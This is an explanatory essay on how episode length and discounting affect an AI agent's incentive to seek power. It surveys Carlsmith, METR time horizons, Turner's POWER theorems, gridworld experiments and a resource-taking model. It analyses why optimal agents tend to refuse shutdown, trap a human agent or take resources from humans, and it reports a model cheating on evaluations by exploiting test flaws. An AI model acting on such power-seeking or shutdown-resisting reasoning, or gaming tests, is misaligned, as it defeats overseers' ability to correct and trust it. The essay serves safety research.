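# How the length of an episode affects an AI agent's incentive to seek power

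## Episodes, horizons and instrumental incentives

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running a command, sending a message or spending money, and observing the result of each. Developers usually give an agent a task with a beginning and an end. The length of the task affects which actions are worth taking, including actions that increase the agent's resources, access and influence. AI safety researchers pay attention to these actions because an agent that has gained a lot of power is harder to correct or switch off, whatever its goal.

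Suppose an agent has one month to raise the profit of an online shop and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards. It could start work on prices and product pages at once, or it could first spend a week opening extra accounts, acquiring more computing power and winning over a supplier as an ally. If the shop earns nothing in that week and a fixed proportion more on every later day, the agent has 23 earning days instead of 30, so the week is worthwhile only if it raises daily profit by more than about 30% (30/23 ≈ 1.30). If the agent has a year, an increase of about 2% is enough, but if it has ten days, daily profit has to more than triple. In all three cases, the agent has the same goal and doesn't care what happens after its end date.

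### Reward, policy and incentive

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the *reward*; in the shop, this is the day's profit. The agent's *policy* is the rule that takes it from what it has observed to what it does next. An *episode* is a stretch of activity with a start and an end, over which the agent's rewards add up to a total:

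r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An *episodic agent* follows whichever policy makes that total largest and gives no weight to later episodes. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps, or the amount of time, left in the episode. For the shop's agent, T is 30 days on the first morning and 10 days on the twenty-first.

An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something because it helps to reach a goal, even though it isn't part of the goal. For example, an agent told to "raise this month's profit" has an instrumental incentive to get more computing power if that would raise the month's profit. *Acquisition* means gaining resources, access or influence beyond what the agent received for the task, such as opening a line of credit in the shop's name without asking. Spending the advertising budget that the owner provided is not acquisition. *Power* is the broader notion, the ability to achieve a wide range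 of goals. An incentive in this sense depends only on which actions would bring the most reward, so an agent can have one without noticing it.

### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline is one way to limit how far ahead an agent looks. Designers also use *discounting*: they multiply reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, the *discount factor*, for each step of delay, so that the agent maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

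With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gets 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away gets less than 1%. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. This is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. It is a rule of thumb, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. 100 steps take 50 minutes for an agent that acts every 30 seconds and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

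Discounting affects an agent's choices in the same way as a fixed chance that the episode will end at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that chance is 1% and the expected length is 100 steps. However many steps it has survived, such an agent still expects 100 more, whereas an agent with a deadline has less time left at every step.

Suppose acquisition takes the shop k days without income and then multiplies its daily profit by m. With T days left before a deadline, acquisition is worthwhile if m(T − k) > T, that is, if m > T/(T − k). For a discounting agent with no deadline, total discounted profit, in units of today's daily profit, is 1/(1−γ) without acquisition and γᵏm/(1−γ) with it, so acquisition is worthwhile if m > 1/γᵏ. This second condition is the same on every date. The table gives the rise in daily profit needed to make a week of acquisition worthwhile, for an agent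 with a 30-day deadline and for a discounting agent with an effective horizon of 30 days (γ ≈ 0.967).

| Day of the decision | Agent with a 30-day deadline | Discounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 30% | 27% |
| Day 11 | 54% | 27% |
| Day 21 | 233% | 27% |
| Day 24 or later | no rise is enough | 27% |

On the first morning, the two agents are nearly alike. By the last week, the agent with a deadline has no incentive left to acquire power, while the discounting agent has as much as it had at the start. If new opportunities of the same size keep arising, the discounting agent will keep taking them. Designers can also combine a deadline with discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 in an episode of 10,000 steps behaves almost like a pure discounter until the last few hundred steps, when the deadline starts to reduce its incentive to acquire power.

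### Where an episode ends

These calculations assume that everyone knows where the episode ends. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) warns that developers can be wrong about this. He distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is the natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a user's conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions.

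The second definition depends on how training works. A training algorithm uses reward to compute gradients, which are small corrections to the model's internal parameters. A consequence of an action can shape the model directly only if it happens before a correction and influences that correction. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no consequence more than six months away can shape the model this way, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter. The two kinds of episode often coincide, because developers tend to reset the environment between intuitive episodes and leave the model no obvious way to affect the next one.

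Carlsmith uses a game to show that training can teach an agent to optimize over a longer period than the intuitive episode, which in this game is a day. Each day the agent either takes 1 point of reward for itself or passes 10 points to the next day's agent. If training rewards only what happens within the day, the agent should take the point. An agent that always passes the points on gets 10 points a day from the second day onwards. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2020, and in Carlsmith's account the result depended on the learning algorithm. Simple policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it has brought more reward within the episode, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, learned with certain settings to pass the points on almost 90% of the time, even though it gave no weight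 to reward from future days.

Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that when an agent has been generous for a while, most of its days follow a generous one, so its estimate of the value of passing the points on includes many of those 10-point gifts and comes out high. The pressure from training extended beyond a single day, although nobody had designed it to.

Selection among whole agents can do the same. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that performs best in the final game. To some degree, this procedure favours agents that can sacrifice early games to do better in the last. Similarly, if the shop's developers run many copies of the agent for a year and keep the one with the best December, they will favour copies that spent November acquiring things, even if the developers call each month an episode. Carlsmith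 thinks that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradients do. He advises inspecting the details of the training process and running experiments before assuming that a chosen unit is the incentivized one.

Even a correct answer limits only what training directly rewards. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith calls a goal that concerns what happens after the episode a *beyond-episode goal*. An agent with such a goal is not an episodic agent, even if its training episodes were short.

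### Run length, planning distance and METR's time horizon

People use "long-horizon" for three different quantities: how long an agent's run lasts, how far ahead the agent optimises, and how long a task it can complete. An agent that answers a shop's emails for a month has a month-long run, but it optimises only minutes ahead if it is rewarded for each email separately and nothing carries over. An agent that places a single order for stock and is rewarded a year later, when the stock has sold, runs for seconds but optimises over a year.

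The best-known measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long human experts take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve to each model's probability of success against the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

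METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model took about 15 hours in a median run on a simulated company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute built as a hacking test. That figure is the length of a run, and the model's METR horizon can't be worked out from it.

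METR's measure gives a rough idea of how long a task developers can usefully assign to the shop agent, and a model that can complete longer tasks can also carry out longer plans to acquire resources. The measure does not show whether the model gives any weight to what happens next week.

The measured horizon has grown fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The latest usable figures come from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,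 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article credits both figures to The Information and does not give the success rate, so "about a week" is approximate and second-hand.

Measurements at this length are also unreliable. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often, by exploiting flaws in the test environment, that the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts. Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is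 much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Time horizons transfer even less well to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at the same success rate were 41 and 33 times as long. Some gap is expected because METR's human times come from capable people new to the project, and an expert who knows it can be far faster. Naam estimates that effect at up to tenfold, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met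 Epoch's standard for an employee. The working-week horizon therefore applies to self-contained tasks with checkable answers, not to work such as running a shop for a month.

### Why developers want long episodes

Much valuable work takes a long time to show results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. An episode that lasts until the result is known lets developers reward the result itself. If the shop's owner scored the agent on each day's profit alone, the agent would learn to cut all advertising, because advertising costs money today and brings in customers next week. Carlsmith describes an alternative in which overseers immediately reward decisions that look likely to raise long-term profit. This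 keeps the incentivized episode short, but it depends on the overseers' judgement, and if it works, it may give the agent a beyond-episode goal.

Demand for labour also gives companies an incentive to lengthen episodes. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents now complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The amount of agent work per researcher per day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour shifts. These figures describe agents in use, not the episodes on which OpenAI trains them, but a company that gets this much work from half-day tasks has reason to train for longer ones.

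### Four views

Researchers hold four different views on how longer episodes affect an AI agent's incentive to acquire power. One is that an agent with more steps ahead of it gains more from keeping its options open, an idea that the formal measure POWER makes precise by averaging over many possible goals. A second is that if an agent cares about nothing after the episode, acquiring power must bring enough benefit before the episode ends to justify the effort, which rules out schemes that are slow or take too many resources. A third is that an agent whose concern really stops at the end of the episode, even one lasting a month, poses a different kind of risk from an agent whose goals extend past it. Finally, some researchers are sceptical of the mathematical arguments because theorems about optimal policies do not tell us what a trained system will do.

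## The view that looking further ahead makes power worth more

The shop's agent had one goal, to raise profit. Some researchers argue more generally that most goals are easier to achieve from a position with many options, and that those options are worth more to an agent that looks further ahead, because it has longer to use them.

The mathematical case for this view comes mainly from Alexander Turner, who developed it as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Turner's 2019 paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, formally defined power and proved theorems about agents that look very far ahead. Turner and colleagues published the final version in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, with more general theorems and more cautious conclusions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats the 2021 paper's main result as one of the most detailed power-seeking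 theorems available and lists several later theorems it inspired.

### How Turner measures power

Turner uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its next state depends only on its current state and action. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent with discount factor γ can get starting from state s.

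A state that is excellent for one reward function may be useless for another. Turner wants to measure the ability to achieve many goals, so he draws reward functions at random and takes the average over all of them:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The factor 1−γ converts the total into an average per step. Without it, the measure would grow without limit as γ approached 1, because more steps would count towards the total. Dividing by γ cancels the discount on the first step after the start. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, with nearer steps counting for more. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

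The definition contains no deadline, so the effective horizon takes the place of T.

### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with three kinds of state. Each reward in the example is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

In a *dead end*, the agent has to stay where it is forever, so its POWER equals its average reward, 1/2, at every discount factor.

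In a *free state*, the agent can go to the better of two states and stay there. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor.

A *two-state loop* falls in between. One way to picture it is a state in which the agent can either stay or visit a neighbour, from which it has to come straight back. Half the time the agent's own state has the higher reward, so it stays and collects the larger number at every step. The other half of the time the neighbour is better, and the agent alternates between the larger number (2/3 on average) and the smaller one (1/3 on average). POWER is then

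½ × 2/3 + ½ × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

At γ = 0, only the next step counts. The agent can get the larger number on that step, so the loop has a POWER of 2/3, the same as the free state. As γ rises, the forced returns count for more, and the loop's POWER falls towards 7/12. The free state's lead over the loop therefore grows from 0 at γ = 0 to 1/12 at γ = 1. The lead reaches 95% of its maximum by an effective horizon of ten steps.

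The free state has more options than either the loop or the dead end, but a longer horizon increases its lead only over the loop. Its lead over the dead end is 1/6 at every discount factor.

### Waiting for more options

Acquiring power usually means giving something up now to have more options later. In a small example from the 2019 paper, one state offers an immediate choice between two final states, and another makes the agent wait one step before choosing among three. With the same random rewards, the immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3. The delayed choice has a POWER of ½(1−γ) + ¾γ, because the agent gets 1/2 on average while it waits and 3/4 on average from the best of three states. The delayed choice has more POWER if γ is more than 2/3, which is an effective horizon of more than 3 steps.

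Turner also proves a general formula for waiting. If the agent has to pass through ℓ steps without any choice, its POWER at the start is

(1−γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end of the wait

This formula shows how far ahead an agent has to look before waiting increases its POWER. If the agent has to wait ten steps for the choice among three states, waiting increases its POWER only if its effective horizon is more than about 25 steps. If the wait is 100 steps, the horizon has to be more than about 247 steps. The required horizon grows roughly in proportion to the wait.

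The threshold also depends on how common high rewards are. Turner's calculations on small examples suggest that when high rewards are rare, the state with more options pulls ahead at a lower discount factor. This makes sense because an agent with only two states to choose from is then less likely to find a good one.

POWER ranks states, but it doesn't settle which action an agent should take. For that, Turner uses *optimality probability*, the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function is random. Another example in the 2019 paper is simple enough to work out in full. The agent can go up to a state where it stays forever, or it can go right to a waiting state and then choose between two final states. Going right is optimal if a weighted average of the waiting state's reward and the better final reward, with weights 1−γ and γ, is higher than the reward for going up. For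 uniformly random rewards, the probability of this is

½(1−γ) + ⅔γ = ½ + γ/6

An agent that looks one step ahead should go right for half of all reward functions. This share rises to 65% with an effective horizon of ten steps and 66.5% with 100 steps, and it can never exceed two thirds. The example directly supports the view, since going right keeps more options open and looking further ahead makes it optimal for more goals. But almost all of the increase happens within the first ten steps, because everything in the environment is within two steps of the start.

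The 2019 paper tries to generalise from such cases with a theorem that connects *instrumental convergence*, meaning that some actions are optimal for more reward functions than others, with changes in optimality probability as γ changes. Turner takes this as a hint that power-seeking becomes more likely as γ approaches 1. The theorem also implied that if no reward function's optimal policy changes with γ, there is no instrumental convergence. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists that implication as a conjecture and proves it only for environments in which every available path is the best one for some reward function. The broadest statement of a link between farsightedness and power-seeking is therefore still unproven.

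### A theorem for every discount factor

An average over reward functions depends on which functions go into it, so someone could make a particular action look attractive by choosing a distribution that favours it. The 2021 paper addresses this by comparing each reward function with rearranged versions of itself.

Suppose an agent can go left to state A, or right to a junction that leads to either B or C. If its reward function gives 1 point for A and nothing for B or C, it should go left. If the point is for B alone or C alone, it should go right. These three reward functions form an *orbit*, the set of all functions made by swapping the same rewards among a set of states, in this case A, B and C. Going right is optimal for two of the three functions.

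In Turner's sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if it holds for at least half of the members of every orbit, not counting ties. An orbit is the set of reward functions made by rearranging the same rewards among the states. The paper applies the same rule to probability distributions over reward functions. If rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, rearranging the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and the claim must hold for it. This definition of "most" does not measure how often developers will give agents one goal or another, because it counts every rearrangement equally, including goals that no developer would choose.

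Proposition 6.9 in the 2021 paper uses this idea to compare two actions. Suppose each path the agent could take after the first action has a counterpart after the second that goes through matching states at matching times. Then, under some further conditions on how the two parts of the environment connect, the second action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, and it leads to at least as much POWER.

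The proof depends on symmetry. If the first action is better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the matching states lets the agent get the same rewards, at the same times, by taking the second action. Each reward function that favours the smaller set of options therefore has a partner that favours the larger set. Because the timing of the rewards doesn't change, this works for any value of γ from 0 to 1.

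Suppose that accepting shutdown puts the agent in a single permanent state on the next step. If it refuses, it can either enter a different permanent state on the next step or continue acting. Refusing therefore gives the agent an option with the same structure as shutdown, plus others. For most reward functions, refusing is at least as likely to be optimal, whether the agent looks two steps ahead or two thousand.

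Proposition 6.9 shows that optimal choices tend towards the larger set of options at each discount factor, but it doesn't compare different discount factors. If refusing is optimal for 60% of an orbit at γ = 0.9, a share of 55%, 60% or 90% at γ = 0.99 would be consistent with the proposition.

The requirement for matching times also limits what the theorem covers. Turner and colleagues conjecture that accumulating resources is optimal for most reward functions because an agent with more resources can do everything it could do with fewer. An agent that spends a week acquiring computing power still has its old options at the end, but they come a week late, so they are not exact copies of the original options. For an agent with a short horizon, that week may be worth more than everything the computing power makes possible.

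The 2019 paper made the much more confident claim that "optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources", based on a theorem about how much each route contributes to an agent's POWER. Under uniformly random rewards, a route that contributes 100 times as much as another is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. But that contribution includes only the reward functions for which the route is optimal. The theorem also compares two routes at a single discount factor, so it doesn't show that the ratio grows with the horizon. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

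### A theorem about where agents end up

Theorem 6.13 in the 2021 paper drops the requirement for matching times, but it covers only agents that maximise their *average reward* per step over an unlimited future. These agents give no weight to how long it takes to reach the states that provide it. This is the limiting case in which γ reaches 1.

In a finite environment, an agent with a fixed policy eventually settles into a long-run pattern, such as staying in one state or cycling through several. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set, and the patterns don't overlap in certain ways. Theorem 6.13 shows that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that such agents tend not to end up in any given permanent state, such as shutdown, if others are available.

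The 2019 paper gives exact figures for a simpler case, in which rewards are independent and identically distributed and every path that is best for some reward function ends in a permanent state. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the probability that the best path ends in a given group of permanent states equals that group's share of all permanent states. If one of 100 reachable permanent states is shutdown, shutdown is optimal for 1% of reward functions. Turner applies this reasoning to games, concluding that most reward functions favour keeping tic-tac-toe going as long as possible and not dying in Pac-Man.

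These results fit the idea of a patient agent that acquires resources first and uses them later, since it loses nothing by waiting. But a real agent with a deadline, or with γ below 1, is not at the limit. The 2021 paper shows that POWER changes continuously with γ, so a state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also has more at every discount factor above some threshold. Turner's thesis adds that the ranking of all states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Neither result specifies how close to 1 γ must be.

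Continuity does not extend Theorem 6.13's conclusion about optimality probability in the same way. An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between two routes to the same final state, even if one passes through much better states, whereas a discounting agent prefers the better route. Delay can also change which final state a discounting agent prefers. Suppose one final state gives a reward of 1 per step but takes an extra step to reach, while another gives 1−ε. A discounting agent prefers the nearer state whenever ε is smaller than 1−γ, but an average-reward agent always prefers the state that gives 1. So for every γ below 1, some reward functions lead the two agents to choose differently.

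### How fast the stakes grow

None of these theorems gives a general rate at which the incentive to gain power grows with the horizon. But we can calculate how much total reward is at stake by reversing the normalisation in the definition of POWER. If one state has more POWER than another and their own rewards are equal on average, multiplying the difference in POWER by γ/(1−γ) gives the difference in total discounted reward.

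The result depends on whether the agent can undo its moves. The 2021 paper shows that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. In total discounted reward, the agent therefore gains at most 1 point on average by being in the better state, however far ahead it looks, because it could move there from the other state in one step.

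The table gives the free state's advantage in total discounted reward over the dead end and over the two-state loop. It also gives the upper limit on one cell's advantage over its neighbour in a maze where the agent can move back and forth.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Free state over dead end | Free state over loop | One maze cell over its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.5 | 0.7 | at most 1 |
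| 0.99 | 100 steps | 16.5 | 8.2 | at most 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 166.5 | 83.2 | at most 1 |

The free state's advantage over the dead end grows almost in proportion to the effective horizon, even though its POWER is always higher by 1/6. If avoiding the dead end means giving up 10 points of reward once, an agent with an effective horizon of ten steps should on average accept the dead end, while an agent with a horizon of 100 steps should avoid it. The free state's advantage over the loop grows in the same way, because an agent in the loop can never do as well as one in the free state. A longer horizon makes almost no difference to the advantage of one maze cell over another.

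This is the best quantitative support for the view, and it applies to losses that the agent can't reverse, such as shutdown or the permanent loss of access to a system. It is also an average over random reward functions, so it doesn't show that the share of goals for which power-seeking is optimal rises at the same rate. In the up-or-right example, that share never exceeded two thirds.

Turner's thesis relates the strength of the tendency to the amount of power at stake rather than to the horizon. The more power is at stake, the greater the proportion of goals that lead to power-seeking. A longer horizon could put more power at stake by bringing more outcomes within reach, but how many more depends on the environment.

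Turner's thesis concludes that, at the limit of γ = 1, no action can be expected to increase the agent's POWER. If the agent can stay where it is, doing so seeks as much POWER as any other action. This is because POWER measures what the agent could achieve if it acted optimally from now on. If it can get more computers later and loses nothing by waiting, those computers already count towards its POWER today. For an extremely patient agent, seeking POWER therefore means not losing options, which makes Turner's measure a better guide to why an agent might resist shutdown than to how much it would acquire. With γ below 1, buying the computers can raise POWER because having them sooner is more valuable.

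### Which action seeks the most POWER

The action that leads to the most POWER can also change with the horizon. In an example from Turner's thesis, an agent can go up, go down or stay put. When γ is close to 0, going down leads to the most POWER. When γ is close to 1, staying put leads to the most and going down to the least.

At γ = 0, only the next choice matters. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent maximizes POWER by moving to the state with the most immediate options. At γ close to 1, the long-run patterns that the agent can still reach matter most, and a state with many immediate options may lead to very few of them. An agent trained on day-long tasks could therefore seek a different kind of power from one trained on year-long tasks. The one trained on day-long tasks might want cash and login credentials that it can use at once, while the other might care more about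 avoiding a contract that it can't get out of.

Seeking POWER can also be a detour. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes an agent that can go north to a state from which it can still reach three final outcomes, or north-east to one from which it can reach only two of the three. At γ = 1 and with uniformly random rewards, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the best outcome is one of the two the agent can reach from the north-eastern state, so it should go there directly.

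A longer horizon can't fix this, because the example already uses the limit of γ = 1. At short horizons, too, the option with less POWER can be optimal for most reward functions. In an example from the thesis, going right leads to more POWER than going up at every γ above 0, but at γ = 0.12 going up is optimal for about 91% of reward functions.

These examples matter because POWER averages over goals the agent might have had, while a real agent pursues the one it has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a related criticism. It accepts that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

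### Gladstone AI's maze experiments

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in a series of *gridworlds*, simple environments in which an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays where it is. For each world, he drew many reward functions at random, giving each cell an independent reward between 0 and 1. He used value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies, to work out how well an optimal agent would do from each cell. He then averaged over the reward functions to produce a map of POWER. He repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99, which correspond to effective horizons of about 1 to 100 steps.

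In a three-by-three grid, an agent in the centre has more POWER than one in a corner, because it has more moves available and is never more than two steps from any cell. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has high POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. A junction's location in the maze makes almost no difference.

An agent's location in the maze matters more when its horizon is longer. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of immediate moves. The agent can reach any cell within 7 steps from the more central junction, but needs at least 10 to reach the far corner from the other. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, while a farsighted agent has more at the central one. As γ rises, the high-POWER cells shift from many scattered junctions to a small cluster near the centre. Harris found the same pattern in an irregular world of 220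 cells and reports seeing it at every scale he tried.

These maps show that fewer positions stand out as the agent looks further ahead, but not that the agent gains more by occupying one of them. Harris coloured each frame of the animation separately, from its own lowest value to its highest, so the colours show only how cells rank at a given discount factor. The agent can reverse every move in these mazes, so the limit on how much POWER can differ between neighbouring cells applies to them. At γ = 0.99, two neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01, and two cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. Turner's thesis shows that at γ = 1, POWER is the same in every cell of such a maze.

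Harris also says in a footnote that absolute POWER always rises with the planning horizon, because an optimal agent's value rises with γ. That argument works for total discounted reward when rewards are positive, but POWER is an average per step. In the two-state loop, it falls from 0.667 to 0.583 as γ goes from 0 to 1. The drop is larger in an example from the thesis, where the agent chooses between two states on its first step and has no choice afterwards. Its POWER is (1−γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2, which falls steadily from 0.667 to 0.5 because the first choice counts for less as the horizon gets longer.

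The footnote is correct for Harris's own mazes, because the agent can stay in any cell. It leaves a cell only if it expects at least as much reward per step by moving on, so giving the future more weight can't lower its average reward per step. This reasoning fails in environments where the agent has to keep moving or where every path eventually leads to the same place.

These calculations all use perfect policies rather than learned ones, so they show what Turner's definition implies in a maze but not what a trained system would do there.

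Harris then put two agents in the same world, one representing a human and the other an AI system with an advantage. He reports that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete for the same useful positions unless someone deliberately aligns their goals. If fewer positions are useful to a farsighted agent, two such agents may be more likely to want the same ones, but Harris says his single-agent results don't establish this.

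In the two-agent worlds, the horizon has its clearest effect when there is a dead-end corridor. When the agents look far enough ahead, the AI agent benefits from being able to trap the human agent inside. To do so, it has to stand at the entrance, which restricts its own movement. In the case Harris describes, the AI agent does better by keeping its own options open than by blocking the corridor, but it still gains when the human agent is somewhere the AI agent could trap it.

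## What the theorems say about a fixed number of steps

Turner's theorems assume discounting or an unlimited future, not a fixed number of steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes the setting as "finite discounted Markov decision problems", where "finite" refers to the number of states and actions, not the number of steps. An older model without discounting is closer to an episodic agent's situation.

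### A model of taking resources

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued informally that most highly capable AI systems would have an incentive to gather resources, whatever their goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) aimed to put this argument into mathematical form.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses one action for each region. It also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and a region's share determines which actions are available there. Actions can use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology that makes new actions possible. A *strategy* is a sequence of actions and allocations that ends with a special action, HALT, in every region. The agent's utility depends only on the final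 state and is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. If the agent is indifferent to h, the region where humans live, it has only instrumental reasons to do anything there.

A *cheap lunch* is a sequence of actions in one region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it and at least one action produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

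Theorem 2 in the paper gives a condition under which the agent must take resources from h. Let u be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from h. Suppose a cheap lunch in h supplies the resources for some plan b in the other regions, and the lunch itself needs only resources that b leaves free. If

U(b) > u

then every optimal strategy takes resources from h. The proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from h gets at most u from the other regions, and h contributes the same constant either way, so plan b does better.

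Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about h. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of h. The agent still takes resources from h in every optimal strategy if

U(b) > u + Δu

For example, if the agent can get 100 points elsewhere without h's resources and 130 with them, the theorem guarantees that the agent takes them if Δu is less than 30.

Neither theorem includes a deadline, but both proofs still hold if every strategy must end within T steps. U(b) and u then stand for what the agent can achieve in that time. A resource that the agent can gain but not use before the end doesn't raise U(b), so it gives the agent no reason to take anything.

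The model also leaves out some of the tradeoffs that make deadlines important. The shop's agent lost a week's income while it acquired things, whereas this agent acts in all regions at once, so taking resources from h never delays its work elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because they take energy to build and return it later. But their formal definition requires every action to return what it used, so a panel that takes a while to return the energy doesn't qualify. The theorems therefore don't cover slow investments, which are the first that a deadline would rule out.

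A deadline can also change which resources are worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent would not leave the Earth alone, and they cite estimates that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. On those figures, an agent with less than about ten days left could get more energy by burning the living matter than by collecting sunlight.

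### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy in each region to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about and is indifferent to region h.

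The paper shows that if the other regions contain at least m zeros at the start, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in h. Suppose a strategy ends with two bits in h intact. If a 0 is left in another region, the agent could have burned one of those two bits and used the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, so the strategy wasn't optimal. If no 0 is left, the agent must have burned a bit in a region it cares about, and it could have done better by burning bits in h instead.

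This proof improves a strategy by adding actions to its end. The agent can delay HALT for any number of steps, so it has no deadline. If the number of steps is fixed at N, the agent can burn at most N bits in h, because it can burn only one per step.

The agent may have no reason to burn even that many bits. In an example that isn't in the paper, a world consists of h and one other region, each with 100 bits. The other region's bits are all 0, and the agent starts with no energy. Energy from a burned bit is available only on the next step, so the agent can flip at most N − 1 bits in N steps. It can also get energy from the other region by burning half of the zeros there to flip the other half.

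| Steps before HALT | Most 1s the agent can make | Most 1s without using h | Fewest bits an optimal strategy burns in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 51 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 76 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 101 or more | 100 | 50 | 100 |

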